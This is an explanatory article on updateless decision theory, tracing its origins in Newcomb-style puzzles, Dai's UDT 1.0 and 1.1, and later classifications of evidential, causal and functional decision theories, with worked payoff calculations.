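# How updateless decision theory handles commitment and correlated choices

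## Newcomb's problem and the wish to have committed earlier

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent carries out the plan that looked best before it observed anything, even when later observations make another action look better. Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), posted on the online forum LessWrong. He had in mind situations in which others predict what the agent will do, or run copies of it, so that its choice is correlated with events it does not cause. Philosophers had by then argued about such situations for forty years, mostly through Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes. In these puzzles, agents who follow the standard theories often end up wishing they had committed to a choice earlier, and UDT came out of attempts to make such commitments unnecessary.

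### Beliefs, acts and policies

Decision theorists rate an option by its expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability given that option. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $5. In the puzzles below, dollars stand in for utility, so an extra dollar is worth the same to an agent however much money they already have.

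An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before observing anything. When the agent learns something, it ordinarily updates by discarding the possibilities that the observation rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. Dai's post uses the example of an urn with five red balls and five white. The prior probability that the second ball drawn will be red is 1/2. If the first ball drawn is red, four of the remaining nine are red, so the updated probability is 4/9. Judgments an agent makes using its prior are called ex ante, and those it makes using updated probabilities are called ex post.

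An act is one thing done on one occasion, such as taking an umbrella. A policy is a complete rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, such as taking the umbrella if the sky is gray and leaving it if the sky is clear. With two kinds of sky and two acts, there are four policies. The distinction hardly matters in everyday decisions, because the best policy ex ante assigns each observation the act that will look best ex post. This is no longer true when somebody else responds to the policy.

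### Two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist at Livermore, invented the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Nozick asked readers to imagine having enormous confidence in a being's power to predict their choices. In the usual version, box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or box B alone. Before the agent chooses, the predictor, whom later writers often call Omega, forecasts the choice. It puts the million in box B if it forecasts that the agent will take B alone, leaves B empty if it forecasts that the agent will take both, and then departs.

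Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the theory takes the probabilities of outcomes to depend causally, not merely evidentially, on the option chosen. Nothing the agent does now can fill or empty box B. If the agent assigns probability p to B being full, the expected value of taking B alone is p × $1,000,000, and that of taking both boxes is p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is. Decision theorists say that taking both *dominates* taking one, meaning that with the rest of the world held fixed, it is sometimes better and never worse.

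Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) compares EDT and CDT in the notation of modern statistics. An EDT agent picks the act a that maximizes E(U | A = a), the average utility among cases in which the act is a. A CDT agent picks the act that maximizes E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention set the act to a. The two averages differ whenever something other than the act links act and outcome, as the predictor's forecast does here.

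Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. The evidential values are then:

- Box B alone: R × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

At R = 0.99, taking one box yields $990,000 on average and taking both yields $11,000. One box does better on average when R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000. Collecting terms gives 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005, so the two theories disagree even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the threshold rises only to 0.55 even if the million is reduced to ten times the sum in box A.

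The R in this calculation has to be the agent's own probability, given everything it knows about itself. Neal discusses a graduate student in philosophy whose predictor asked her only whether she was one. If she knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, she can work out before deciding that box B is empty. She then can't infer anything from the predictor's excellent record about what would follow from taking one box, and EDT no longer gives her a reason to do so.

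Nozick found that almost everyone thinks the answer is obvious, but that people "seem to divide almost evenly" over what it is. Newcomb himself would have taken only box B. Benford, who had worked with him, reports in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) that his reason was "why fight a God-like being?" Neal, writing 57 years after Nozick, still sees no consensus. He thinks taking both boxes is right against any predictor one could build today, which would work from statistical patterns. Against a near-perfect predictor, which he thinks would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, he favors taking only box B even on causal grounds, because the agent cannot tell whether it is the simulation whose choice determines what goes in the box.

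One-boxers like to ask two-boxers why they are not rich if they are so rational. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (Yudkowsky 2008) quotes a reply by the philosopher James Joyce. His two-boxer, Rachel, wishes she were the type who leaves the $1,000, because people of that type find a million waiting. Joyce argues that she is wishing for their options, and that taking the extra $1,000 is still the better choice given the options she has. Yudkowsky answers that Omega doesn't reward a type of person, since it pays anyone it expects to take one box, however that person reasons. If Rachel envies nothing about a one-boxer except her choice, she could make the same choice herself.

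To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an action that one might later prefer not to take. An agent can do this by signing a contract to forfeit more to a third party than it could gain by backing out. The two camps agree that an agent who can bind itself to one box before the predictor examines it should do so. Causal decision theorists accept this because the binding causes the predictor to fill box B. A CDT agent offered the same contract a minute after the prediction would refuse it, even though it has learned nothing new about the boxes, because its actions can no longer affect the prediction.

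An agent is dynamically consistent if it never departs from a plan it adopted earlier, and here the CDT agent is not. LessWrong's entry on UDT compares this with setting an alarm clock, which seems like a good idea in the evening and a bad one at dawn. The sleeper gives rewards more weight as they get closer, whereas the CDT agent values money the same way throughout.

An EDT agent takes one box without any contract, but it does badly in other problems. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would be evidence of the lesion, so the EDT agent abstains and gives up the pleasure without becoming any healthier. (Some refinements of EDT avoid this result, but they also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.) Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use precommitment to separate the two cases. A CDT agent would gladly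 bind itself to take one box, but it would refuse to bind itself not to smoke, because doing so would not remove the lesion. A decision theory should treat the cases differently, because the predictor's forecast depends on what the agent is disposed to do and the lesion does not.

### When the agent has already seen the outcome

In two problems related to Newcomb's, EDT does no better than CDT. The first is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take it to the city if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the payment, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether a promise to pay is sincere. The agent values its life at $1,000,000. The question is whether it should pay once it is in the city.

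The second is the transparent Newcomb problem, in which the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor fills box B if it forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing *both boxes full*. Neal notes that some versions with visible contents are not quite coherent, since a contrary person who takes one box when B is empty and both when B is full would falsify any forecast of how many boxes they take. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version in which the predictor forecasts one entry in the agent's policy, its response to two full boxes, so the forecast can be correct even when the agent never sees them full.

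The value of each policy ex ante, with an accuracy of 99% in both problems, is as follows.

| Problem | Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | Pay on arrival | 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) | −$10,990 |
| Hitchhiker | Keep the money | 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 | −$990,000 |
| Transparent boxes | Leave A if B is full, take A if B is empty | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 | $990,010 |
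| Transparent boxes | Always take both | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 | $11,000 |

In each problem the first policy is better by $979,010, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that the two problems are equivalent. Before the driver or the predictor has decided, a CDT agent and an EDT agent would each pay almost any amount below $979,010 to be bound to the first policy.

Afterwards, both agents change their minds. Once in the city, the CDT agent reasons that paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. The EDT agent also refuses to pay, but for a different reason. In the original Newcomb problem, its act was evidence about the contents of a closed box, but now it has already seen the contents, or the city. If it sees that box B is full, the probability that B is full is 1 whether it takes one box or two, so taking only one just loses it $1,000. It therefore takes both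 boxes, and it keeps the driver's money. An agent that foresees this cannot sincerely promise to pay, so the driver leaves it in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an EDT agent about to face the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. Economists usually hold that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something, so this is an awkward recommendation for a theory of rationality.

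Many people would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker but take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to framing and to a sense of moral debt to the rescuer, and they recommend giving up the $1,000 in both cases. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had. Binding oneself also takes foresight and sometimes money, and an agent who would act the same way without it needs neither.

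The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disagrees in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that with the boxes open, taking both is rational because it is guaranteed to bring in $1,000 more. He grants that nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up a millionaire. The two sides agree on the payoffs, but Yudkowsky and Soares compare what different policies earn across all the situations they lead to, while Schwarz compares acts in the situation the agent is in. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept the consequence that a rational agent's later choices may go against its earlier plans.

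### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The same clash of standards appears without a predictor in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

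| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection dominates, since a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) builds the prisoner's dilemma out of Newcomb's boxes. Each prisoner may take a transparent box containing $1,000. Declining it gains him nothing, but his partner then receives a million dollars in an opaque box. The partner's decision replaces the forecast in Newcomb's problem. If the partners think alike, a prisoner who declines can expect that the other has declined too. If the partner is an exact copy, either both cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each. A CDT agent still defects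 against its copy, because its own choice does not cause the copy's. If it could have bound itself before being copied, it would have chosen to cooperate, because the copy would have inherited the commitment.

### From timeless to updateless

Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher, approached these puzzles by thinking about self-modifying programs. A program with access to its own source code can precommit easily by rewriting itself. In his 2008 post, he observed that a program built to take both boxes would rewrite itself to take only one if it expected to face Newcomb's problem. He also said that he had a decision theory that made this rewriting unnecessary, but that he had set it aside because the write-up was turning into a small book.

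Meanwhile, in March 2009, Vladimir Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging*, a problem in which a predictor asks for money after a coin has landed the wrong way. Had it landed the other way, the predictor would have paid far more to anyone willing to hand over the money after losing. Dai's post followed on August 13, before the theory was called "updateless". He explained that there seemed "little hope" of Yudkowsky publishing soon, so he had tried to build an alternative from ideas already on the forum and some of his own.

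Six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky outlined timeless decision theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). An agent following the theory chooses as though it controlled the output of the computation it carries out, wherever else that computation runs, including inside a predictor. Yudkowsky illustrated this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who reads 56,088 on one knows what the other shows, though no signal has passed between them. He conceded that his theory still had open problems, and that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of them. The full paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*, appeared in 2010. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017, keeps the earlier theory's central idea that an agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed.

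Dai had meanwhile found a fault in his own proposal. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, he published a corrected version on February 18, 2010, in which the agent chooses a whole policy (UDT 1.1) instead of a single act (UDT 1.0).

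## Deciding without updating

In UDT 1.0, the first version of Dai's theory, an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility under its prior, even after it has made observations. Dai wrote the theory for an artificial agent, whose decisions come from a program that a predictor can run, copy or analyze. This let him say exactly what depends on a decision, including things the decision does not cause.

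### World programs

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent's decision program is S. It takes as input a string of bits, X, that records everything the agent remembers and senses, and it outputs a string, Y, that encodes what the agent does. The agent can read its own source code, but running S wouldn't answer Dai's question of how S ought to work.

Dai begins by asking what follows if S returns Y on input X rather than some other string. Any program that calls S on X, running it as one of its own steps, will receive Y and continue from there. Dai calls what happens next in such a program the computational consequences of Y. Other programs contain no copy of S but do contain a differently written program that always gives the same output as S on the same input. S's output also determines what happens in those programs, and Dai calls these effects logical consequences. A program also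 has a logical connection to S if it always returns the first bit of S's output or agrees with S on only some inputs.

Dai treats the physical universe as a program too, called a world program, which runs S somewhere inside it. S may run in the agent's own body, or in a predictor who works out what S would return. An agent that doesn't know which program describes its world has a list of candidates, P1, P2 and so on, and a utility function over execution histories, which are complete records of how the programs run. If the agent cares about each candidate separately, its preferences reduce to a fixed weight for each program, which acts as a prior probability, and a utility for each way that program might run. Dai suggested that by default the list should include all mathematical structures, since nobody can rule out that they all physically exist, as they do in the physicist Max Tegmark's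 "Level 4 multiverse".

Working out how a program would run if S returned Y is a mathematical problem, usually too long for the agent to solve. Dai therefore assumes a subroutine he calls the "mathematical intuition", which assigns probabilities to the possible execution histories for each output S could give. He leaves open how to build it and how to translate human wishes into preferences about programs.

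When the input X arrives, a UDT 1.0 agent goes through these steps:

1. It lists the outputs it could return.
2. For each output, it uses its mathematical intuition to assign a probability to every combination of execution histories.
3. It multiplies each combination's probability by its utility and adds up the products.
4. It returns the output with the largest total.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the total for an output Y as

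EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

The expected utility of answering X with Y is a sum over every combination E of execution histories. Each term is the probability M that the programs would run as E describes if S answered X with Y, multiplied by the utility U of E. For any given X and Y, the probabilities add up to one. McAllister points out that M requires only enough information about the world programs to produce these probabilities, not their full source code.

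In this procedure, the agent never discards a possibility because X has ruled it out. M uses X to identify which of S's answers the agent is choosing. The sum still includes programs that never call S with X, at the weights they had before X arrived. Dai notes that the agent can skip a program that never calls S with X and is also logically independent of what S returns. Such a program would add the same amount to every total, so the agent doesn't need to set its probability to zero and rescale the others.

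### Counterfactual mugging

The agent's decision can therefore depend on worlds it knows are not its own, as in Nesov's puzzle, counterfactual mugging. In Dai's version, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The agent learns that the coin has landed heads. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov gave heads and tails the opposite roles and ruled out some easy reasons for paying. The coin is deterministic, so there is no parallel world in which a payer's double collects the reward, and the agent will never meet Omega again.

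Dai models the situation with a short world program that takes the coin's result as its input and starts the agent's balance at $100. After heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and deducts $100 if S answers "give $100". After tails, it runs Omega's prediction routine on S and adds $10,000 if the forecast is that S would give $100 on the input "heads". The agent gives each run a weight of one half. With a perfect predictor, the balances are:

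| S's answer to "heads" | Balance if heads | Balance if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Keep $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that updates would ignore the tails column after learning that the coin landed heads, compare $0 with $100, and keep its money. A UDT 1.0 agent compares $5,050 with $100 and pays, which many philosophers would call irrational once the coin has landed.

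Omega does not have to be a perfect predictor. Let g be the probability that it forecasts payment if S gives the money, and k the probability that it forecasts payment if S keeps it. The averages become:

- Give: ½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000g) = 50 + 5,000g
- Keep: ½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000k) = 100 + 5,000k

Giving is better when 5,000 × (g − k) > 50, or g − k > 0.01. This means a forecast of payment must be more than one percentage point likelier if S gives the money than if it keeps it. If Omega is equally good at recognizing payers and refusers, it must be right more than 50.5% of the time. Both g and k come from the agent's mathematical intuition. If the agent judged that Omega's forecast was unrelated to S, g and k would be equal and the agent would keep the $100.

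CDT and EDT agents would also agree to pay if someone asked them early enough. LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* works out when they would stop agreeing, assuming Omega bases its forecast on a scan of the agent.

| When the agent has to commit itself | CDT | EDT | UDT 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| After the scan, before the result is known | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
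| After hearing that it must pay | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

As in Newcomb's problem, the CDT agent agrees to pay only while its commitment can still affect the forecast. The EDT agent stops agreeing once it knows it is in the branch without a prize. According to the entry, however, either agent may still pay after the coin has landed if it thinks it might be the simulation Omega is using to test its response.

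A commenter on Nesov's post proposed a more realistic version. A company has two raffle tickets left at $100 each, and one wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbor Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would feel that they owed Bob $100, even though the ticket is now worthless. Other commenters replied that you will still live next door to Bob, and that you would have received the prize whether or not you were the sort of person who repays him. In Nesov's puzzle, by contrast, the agent will not deal with Omega again, and the prize depends on the agent's willingness to pay.

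Another commenter invented No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who *would refuse* to pay Omega. Suppose the agent's prior gives a probability of p to a world containing No-mega and 1 − p to one containing Omega. A disposition to pay is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and a disposition to refuse is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. A UDT 1.0 agent makes this comparison even after it meets Omega, because No-mega's payment depends on the same answer the agent is about to give. The case for paying therefore assumes a prior that makes beings who reward payers at least twice as likely as beings who reward refusers by the same amount.

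### What an updateless agent does with information

An updateless agent still uses what it sees, despite its name. Dai included an example to show this, in which somebody draws all ten balls, one at a time, from an urn with five red balls and five white. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for the draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color that came up, so a confident mistake lowers its score a lot. The world program runs through one possible order of the balls and, before each draw, calls S with the list of colors so far as the input.

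Consider what S should answer when the input is "red", after a single draw. Half of all the orders start with a red ball, and S receives this input only in those. In 4/9 of them, the second ball is red too. If S answers y, the part of the average score that depends on y is

½ × [4/9 × log y + 5/9 × log(1 − y)]

This average is highest where 4/(9y) = 5/(9(1 − y)), which gives y = 4/9. An agent that updated on the first ball would discard the orders that start with a white ball and get the same answer. The UDT 1.0 agent keeps those orders, but they add the same amount to the average whatever S outputs in response to "red", so they don't change the best y.

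In the sample run that Dai printed, the agent's first three forecasts for red are 0.5, 0.44 and 0.375, and every forecast equals the share of the remaining balls that are red. The fifth red ball comes out on the seventh draw, and from then on the agent gives red a probability of zero. An agent that ignored its observations would have kept forecasting 0.5.

The expected utility of any answer Y splits into two parts in the same way:

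EU(Y) = P(X) × E(U | X) + P(not X) × E(U | not X)

Here P(X) is the prior probability that the agent receives the input X, and each term is calculated assuming that S answers X with Y. An agent that updates considers only E(U | X), its expected utility given what it has seen. It chooses the same Y as a UDT 1.0 agent if the choice of Y affects neither the probability of X nor the expected utility when X does not arrive. The urn case meets both conditions. Counterfactual mugging fails the second, because the agent's answer to "heads" determines what it gets after tails. Parfit's hitchhiker fails the first, because an agent that would refuse to pay in the city is unlikely to get there.

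In most decisions nobody is predicting the agent's responses to observations it may never make, so both conditions hold. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* notes that updating makes no difference to what agents do in normal problems. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) add in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an updateless agent can always respond to its observations as an updating agent would, and will do so when that is the best plan, but an updating agent can't always imitate an updateless one.

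According to the economic theorists Hanany and Klibanoff, the main justification for Bayesian updating is dynamic consistency, since an agent that maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule will carry out the plan it would have made in advance. This no longer holds when somebody else's actions depend on a forecast of the agent's later choices. The agent must then give up either the plan or updating, and an agent that follows UDT gives up updating.

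### Blackmail by letter

A UDT agent pays in counterfactual mugging but keeps its money in XOR blackmail, where an EDT agent pays. "XOR" is the programmer's term for "exactly one of the two". Soares and Fallenstein introduced the problem as "evidential blackmail", and Yudkowsky and Soares later gave it its present form, a letter about termites.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent's house has termites, which would cost the agent $10,000. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether the house has termites, then considers sending the agent a letter asking for $100. It sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and the agent will pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and the agent will not pay. The agent has just received the letter, which explains all of this.

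| Response to the letter | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Letter comes, lose $100 | No letter, lose $10,000 | −$199 |
| Refuse | No letter, lose nothing | Letter comes, lose $10,000 | −$100 |

Termites cost both kinds of agent $100 on average. Payers lose another $99 on average, because in 99 cases out of 100 they receive a letter and send $100 for nothing. In Soares and Fallenstein's original story, a trading program faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher who has read its code asks for $100 million. By the same arithmetic, a program that pays loses $100.2 million on average and one that refuses loses $600,000.

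After receiving the letter, an EDT agent reasons that if it pays, the house must be free of termites, and if it refuses, the house must have them. Losing $100 is better news than losing $10,000, so it pays. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that self-knowledge doesn't help here, although it does in the smoking lesion problem. An EDT agent that already knows it is going to pay will still pay. Anyone who can predict such an agent can keep taking money from it by sending it good news.

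CDT and UDT agents both refuse, but they disagree about what would happen if they paid. The CDT agent takes the letter and the condition of the house as fixed, so it thinks paying would mean losing another $100. If it has termites, it must imagine that the predictor, which is never wrong, has made a mistake. A UDT 1.0 agent with termites thinks that if its answer to the letter were to pay, the letter would not have come but the termites would still be there. Its answer affects how often it receives letters, but not whether its house has termites.

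Among people who have received the letter, those who pay lose $100 and those who refuse lose $10,000, which a defender of EDT could cite in favor of paying. The table instead averages over everybody who might have received a letter, which is the comparison the prior calls for. Sjölander complains that philosophers often rank decision theories by their results without saying how they measure success, and this problem shows why the choice of measure matters. Even among recipients, though, there is a reason not to pay. The predictor writes to refusers only when they have termites, so every refuser who gets a letter has them, and paying would not have removed them.

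### Two separate ideas

UDT 1.0 differs from CDT in two ways that people often confuse. It evaluates actions using the prior, and it counts the logical consequences of the agent's output, including those inside predictors and copies. Soares and Fallenstein treat these as separate insights. They trace the first to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing between overall policies. They say that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn independently arrived at the second.

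An agent could adopt either idea without the other. In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, neither player observes anything before choosing, so the prior and updated probabilities are the same. The choice depends on whether the player counts its copy's move as a consequence of its own decision. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent might accept that the predictor's forecast follows from its own decision procedure. If it then updates on seeing that box B is full, it treats the million as certain and takes both boxes.

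*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses this separation to classify decision theories. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. In Newcomb's problem, the variables are the agent's act, the prediction and the payoff. A *mechanised* graph adds a variable for each of these, called its mechanism, which fixes how it responds to whatever influences it. The act's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which assigns an act to each possible observation. An arrow runs from the decision rule to the prediction's mechanism, because a good predictor responds to the kind of agent it is facing.

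The graph shows what an agent following each theory holds fixed when comparing options. Intervening on the act cuts its link to the decision rule, so the prediction stays the same. A CDT agent imagines its choice this way and takes both boxes. If the intervention sets the decision rule instead, both the act and the prediction change.

MacDermott and colleagues sort decision theories along two dimensions. The first is whether a theory is evidential, causal or functional. An evidential theory treats the choice as evidence, a causal theory treats it as a physical intervention, and a functional theory treats it as an intervention on an algorithm's output wherever the algorithm runs. The second is whether the theory is updateful or updateless. An updateful agent evaluates acts given its observation, while an updateless agent evaluates decision rules without conditioning on any observation. The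 two dimensions give six theories. In the table, do(...) marks something set by intervention.

| Theory | What the agent maximizes | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E(U given act, observation) | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | E(U given do(act), observation) | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | The same as CDT, in a logical model | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
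| Updateless EDT | E(U given rule) | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E(U given do(rule)) | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | The same as updateless CDT, in a logical model | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The transparent-box problem exactly separates the updateful theories from the updateless ones, and the dilemma with a copy separates the two causal theories from the other four. The original Newcomb problem is a poor test of either difference, because any one of the changes to CDT is enough to make the agent take one box. Someone who takes one box may therefore accept only one of the ideas behind UDT, and may still defect against a copy or refuse to pay Parfit's driver.

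XOR blackmail fits the scheme too. An EDT agent pays because it conditions on having received the letter. An *updateless* EDT agent would refuse, because the rule of paying averages −$199 and the rule of refusing averages −$100. Judging by the prior is therefore enough to protect an evidential agent from this kind of blackmail.

UDT itself is harder to classify. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, Dai took EDT's view of consequences, and UDT 1.0 is EDT without conditioning on the observation. The entry also quotes Soares, who recalls that Dai does not endorse the causal graphs that FDT uses and hopes to get the same results by conditioning on probabilities for logical facts. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that Dai intended UDT to be evidential but prefer to group it with FDT, because the same things seem to depend on a decision in both theories.

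The disagreement matters in the smoking lesion problem, where the lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, argues that UDT recommends smoking. If the lesion makes people choose to smoke, it must have determined part of their decision program before they had any say in it. Under UDT, the agent chooses what the program should be without treating any part of it as already fixed, so it disregards the correlation. One commenter thought that reframing the problem to get the right answer seemed like cheating. A purely evidential agent, even an updateless one, would take the correlation into account and might abstain. MacDermott and colleagues doubt that the problem is well defined, and know of no other kind of case in which updateless EDT and FDT seem to disagree.

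MacDermott and colleagues also compare what an agent would have to know to use each theory. For EDT, it could watch similar agents in the same situation and record how they fare. CDT requires an experiment that randomly assigns acts to such agents, and updateless CDT requires one that randomly assigns decision rules. FDT requires knowing what would happen if an algorithm had a different output everywhere at once, and nobody can say, even in principle, how to find that out. They conclude that updateless EDT, which needs only observation, is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Dai's theory has the same gap where the mathematical intuition has to supply its probabilities.

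The classification also simplifies UDT 1.0 by having the updateless agent in these graphs choose a whole decision rule, whereas a UDT 1.0 agent chooses only its answer to the input it has received. The two procedures agree in all the problems above because each problem puts only one of the agent's answers in question.

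## Choosing a whole policy at once

UDT 1.0 can go wrong when the agent's outputs for different inputs must be coordinated. Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best policy overall. In *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010), he gave an apparent counterexample and changed the theory so that the agent chooses its whole policy in one step.

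### Two copies with different labels

Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number, then picks option A or option B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they pick different options and nothing if they pick the same one. The copies run the same program, S, and want the same outcome. If the agent had thought about the game before Omega copied it, it could have decided that copy 1 would take A and copy 2 would take B.

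A UDT 1.0 agent that receives the input "1" has to estimate what S would answer to "2". Suppose it considers A and B equally likely, regardless of its own choice. Each option is then worth $5, so the agent needs a rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first option alphabetically. The other copy faces the same tie and breaks it the same way, so both choose A and get nothing. Recognizing that the copies think alike doesn't help, because if the agent expects the other copy to match its choice, each option is worth $0 and they are tied again.

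A designer could give the agent a mathematical intuition that assigns probability 1 to copy 1 taking A and copy 2 taking B. The agent would then win, but only because the designer had solved the game and built in the solution. The mathematical intuition is meant to be a general procedure for estimating what programs do, and nothing in this game indicates which copy would take which option.

### The red and green buttons

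UDT 1.0 can fail even without a tie, as an example in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) shows. An experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It remembers these rules throughout.

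Let q be the probability the agent gives to its other self pressing red, and suppose it thinks its own choice makes no difference to q. The two buttons are then worth:

- Red: 5 × q
- Green: 10 × (1 − q)

Red is better when 5q > 10 − 10q, or q > 2/3. At q = 0.8, for example, red is worth $4 and green $2. An agent with this expectation on both occasions presses red twice and collects $5, half of what it could have had. It was also right that its other self would probably press red, so experience would give it no reason to change its mind.

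Some correlation between the two presses may not be enough to make the agent press green. Let r be the probability that the other press matches if the agent presses red, and g the probability that it matches if the agent presses green. Red is worth 5r and green 10g, so the agent presses red whenever r is more than twice g. With r = 0.95 and g = 0.4, the agent thinks pressing green makes another green press much more likely, but still prefers red, by $4.75 to $4. If it were certain that its other self would match either press, it would press green.

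Demski and colleagues point out that the failure depends on telling the agent which attempt this is. If both occasions looked the same, S would receive the same input twice and have to give the same output. A UDT 1.0 agent would then be choosing both presses at once, and would take $10 over $5. For the same reason, it cooperates with an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma when both copies receive the same input, but giving the copies different labels, even irrelevant ones, is enough to make it treat their choices as two separate decisions.

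### UDT 1.1

In the revised theory, UDT 1.1, the agent compares complete policies. McAllister writes a policy as a function f that assigns an output to every input. The mathematical intuition M now gives the probability that the world programs would run as E describes if the agent implemented f. The expected utility of the policy is

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

When an input X arrives, the agent does the following:

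1. It sets X aside without using it.
2. It calculates EU(f) for every policy it might implement.
3. It selects the policy f* with the highest total, breaking any tie by a fixed rule.
4. It looks at X and returns f*(X).

The second and third steps don't depend on X, so the agent can do them once and remember the result.

Demski and colleagues state both versions in a notation where π* is the agent's actual policy, o is an observation, u is the agent's utility, and E_p is an expectation under the prior p.

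- UDT 1.0: π*(o) is the action a that maximizes E_p(u | π*(o) = a).
- UDT 1.1: π* is the policy π that maximizes E_p(u | π* = π).

Both versions are updateless, since each uses the prior. A UDT 1.0 agent supposes that one entry in its policy takes a certain value and has to guess the others. A UDT 1.1 agent supposes a value for every entry, which leaves nothing about its own behavior to guess. In the button game, it compares four policies:

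| | Green the second time | Red the second time |
|---|---|---|
| **Green the first time** | $10 | $0 |
| **Red the first time** | $0 | $5 |

The agent picks green twice, whatever it might have predicted about its other self. In the game with labeled copies, two of the four policies win $10 and the other two win nothing. The winning policies still tie, but the tie is now harmless because neither copy has used its label yet. Both do the same calculation, so a fixed rule selects the same winning policy in each. If each copy tossed its own coin instead, the problem would return, because copy 1 might follow one winning policy while copy 2 followed the other.

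An agent can't set aside its label if it learned the label earlier and adjusted its probabilities, because the label is then part of its prior. The revised procedure also takes far more computation, since ten possible inputs and two outputs give 20 input–output pairs but 1,024 policies. But Demski and colleagues need fewer assumptions to prove that an agent doesn't want to rewrite itself if it uses UDT 1.1 rather than UDT 1.0.

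### Players on the same team

We can describe the button game as a game between two players, one for each attempt, who share a utility function. A combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Pressing green twice is an equilibrium, and so is pressing red twice, because if only one player switches from red to green, the payoff falls from $5 to nothing. The players never disagree about which outcome is better, but they can still fail to reach the best one.

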